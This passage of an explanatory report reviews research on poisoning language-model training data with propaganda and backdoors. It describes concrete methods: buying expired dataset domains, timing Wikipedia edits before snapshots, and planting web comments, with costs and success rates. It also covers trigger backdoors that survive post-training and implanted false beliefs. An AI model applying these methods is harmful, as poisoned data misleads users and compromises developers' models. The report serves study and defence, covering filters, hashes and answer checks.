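The study supports a narrower claim than DFRLab's, which was that 250 documents can "compromise the answers of even very large" models. The models malfunctioned only when the prompt contained the trigger, which nobody asking about Ukraine would type by accident. Training data would also contain thousands of documents that contradict a false claim about the war. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, while the model DFRLab tested had 405 billion. The study therefore gives no estimate of how many Pravda articles it would take to change a chatbot's account of the war.

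### Expired domains and timed edits

Souly and colleagues put the documents into the training data themselves. Two years earlier, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways an outsider could do it.

The first attack targeted datasets of captioned images. The people who maintain these datasets often publish only a list of web addresses, because storing billions of pictures is expensive and raises copyright problems. Each developer then downloads whatever is at those addresses at the time. Some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put up different pictures. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of either of two popular datasets.

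Researchers bought a few domains that image datasets link to, served no pictures from them, and recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of a dataset. The resulting model misidentified their chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. They searched two datasets for signs that someone had already tried such an attack and found none.

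The other attack used Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train models on periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia. The copying software worked through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate, usually to within half an hour, when it would reach a particular one. A false edit made just beforehand would stay in the copy even if a volunteer removed it from the live site minutes later. The researchers, who made no edits themselves, estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5 per cent of English articles, though Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried to edit so many. Most of the other language editions they examined were more exposed.

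The maintainers of six image datasets responded by publishing a cryptographic hash for each picture, a digital fingerprint that changes if the file does. Checking downloads against these hashes stops the attack but also rejects images that have changed harmlessly, such as those a website has resized. In one older dataset, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched their originals.

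For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day so that it could include volunteers' corrections. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50 to 90 per cent. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't record a change to the copying process.

Common Crawl can't easily catch planted documents by comparing pages with trusted originals or relying on volunteers to review changes, because it has no such originals and no volunteers review the whole web.

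### Comments that reach the training data

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in the comments under web pages would end up in a training set. They scanned about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, swapped real comments for planted ones in their own copies, and ran the results through filters that developers use:

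Pr[included] = Pr[page has comments] × Pr[comment survives text extraction] × Pr[page passes the filters]

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

At that rate, an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the data. Almost all the failures would be on pages without comments, so an attacker who skipped those would need far fewer attempts. However, the simulation left out moderators and spam filters, which would delete many planted comments before a crawler arrived.

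Filters may also stop gibberish more reliably than propaganda. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's preferences.

### Reciting and believing

DFRLab's completion test measures only whether a model has retained the text of RT's article. A model that can recite the article may also have memorised the debunkings, and may still call the article false when a user asks about it.

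In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard for belief. A model has to use a false claim in related tasks, keep to it when challenged, and represent it internally much as it represents true statements. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 invented documents for each false claim. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then gave the model tasks such as writing code for a smart oven.

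Models trained this way mostly acted on plausible falsehoods and defended them, even after the researchers told them their training had included something false. Claims that contradict basic science, such as a different law of gravity, held up less well. Training documents can therefore give a model something very like a belief. But the invented documents made up half of the added training material, a share that no propagandist can reach in a web crawl.

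Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the share of false statements. They gave models extra training on text that dealt only with the facts under test, such as the capital of France. When 10 per cent of it was false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. When half was false, they did so 27 to 33 per cent of the time, and at 90 per cent or more the rate was above 55 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives the last figure for everything from 50 per cent upwards, which its own results contradict.)

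These results suggest that Pravda's share of the whole web may matter less than its share of everything written about a particular claim. That share is tiny for the war in general, but it could be close to 100 per cent in a data void, such as an event that the network's sources invented. The experiment did not test ordinary training on a full web crawl, where the same few pages would make up far less of the text.

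### The number fades and the story stays

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used real misinformation from Australia's bushfires in January 2020. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged only 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

The researchers gave a model extra training on text that included 100 passages based on the posts, which made up 1.76 per cent of the text. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. In 15 of 36 answers, the model asserted that police had arrested arsonists, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the questions didn't mention arson. Some answers omitted the inflated figure of 183 but still described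 the arrests, so a fact-checker who searched only for that number would have missed them.

Their other experiment tested whether false answers carry over into decisions. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. When tested directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95 per cent of the time. The researchers then used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a city in a guessing game. This process picked the planted city only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

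Direct questions can therefore exaggerate the effect of planted text, but they can also miss it. With less planted text, some models still preferred the right capital when asked directly, even though their answers in the game had shifted towards the wrong one.

### Chinese state media in training data

The best evidence about real propaganda on a large scale concerns China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) took newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted and articles from an official study app, then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a training collection derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million of the collection's Chinese-language documents (1.64 per cent) matched. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 3 to 24 per cent.

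The researchers then trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model further on the scripted articles, followed by standard training as an assistant. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. Training on random Chinese web pages shifted the answers in the same direction, but less.

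Llama's earlier training included relatively little Chinese, so 6,400 articles probably influenced it more than they would a model already proficient in the language. But commercial models show a similar pattern. When GPT-3.5 answered the same political questions in both languages, human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time. Waight and colleagues concede that each of their studies has other possible explanations, and they base their argument on the combined results.

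They also think the influence has been unintentional so far, because the Chinese government wrote these articles for human readers. A state with enough newspapers may be able to get its content into training data without building a separate network of websites.

### Whether later training removes the effect

After the first stage of training, developers turn a model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and on feedback, which is called post-training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive post-training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) had found that gibberish produced in response to a trigger and planted preferences could survive it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a trigger that makes an AI agent issue a command of the attacker's choice.

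| Study | What the researchers planted | Share of training text | What remained after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* | Gibberish after a trigger | 0.001% | The trigger still worked |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | A chosen command after a trigger | 0.1% | The stronger of two designs still worked in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters |
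| Graf and colleagues | A preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus | 0.001% to 0.1% | About 40% of the shift in the smallest model, under 15% in the largest |

Triggered behaviour seems to survive post-training better than a general preference. Post-training examples don't contain the trigger, so they do little to remove the response, but their many ordinary questions and answers may dilute a preference. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models and measures. The agent study, for instance, counted the backdoor as working if any of 32 attempts produced the command.

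Graf and colleagues' result is the more relevant one for propaganda, and it is fairly reassuring. But their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters. Waight and colleagues, and Tian and Rizoiu, trained much larger models on propaganda or misinformation, and not all of those models lost it as easily.

### Filtering

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose training data excludes pages in any language from EU-sanctioned domains, including the Pravda network's. The developers also filtered Russian-language text by topic, but not text in other languages, because they considered that people writing in those languages could publish a range of views. They believed they were the first to filter training data for Russian state propaganda in this way. Blocking a domain is easy and removes little else of value. Filtering by topic catches copies on other sites, but it may also remove honest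 reporting by Russian journalists in exile.

Filtering training data against a list of domains misses copies hosted on other sites, just as filtering a chatbot's search results does. Only 12 per cent of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from a known government or news site.

Developers also need enough reliable text to train on. In the English data that Li and colleagues examined, outlets under government control supplied 39 per cent of state media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. Much of the recent rise came from independent public broadcasters and other publishers blocking crawlers. The figures apply 2025 labels to every year, and those labels count US government broadcasters such as Voice of America as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share still rose from 33 to 82 per cent.

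### Is retraining the only cure?

Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Ordinary post-training removed most of the preference that Graf and colleagues had planted in their larger models. These results don't support DFRLab's claim that once harmful content is in a model, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain".

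Repairs that are cheaper than retraining can be incomplete. When Tian and Rizoiu trained their models on the correct capitals, the models answered direct questions correctly again, but some of the damage to their decisions remained. A developer who checked only the direct answers would have missed it. Retraining on filtered data is the surest remedy, and AI companies regularly train new models anyway, so they can filter the data for the next one without paying for an extra training run.

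A company can check a model's answers before users see them. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarises an experiment by Alber and colleagues, who put medical misinformation into 0.001 per cent of a model's training data. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8 per cent, while scores on standard tests stayed the same. The researchers then compared the model's answers with a structured database of medical knowledge. The comparison caught about 92 per cent of the harmful answers, though about a fifth of the answers it flagged were harmless. This works in medicine because specialists have already compiled much of what doctors know, but nobody could compile a similar database for last week's fighting in Ukraine before users started asking about it.
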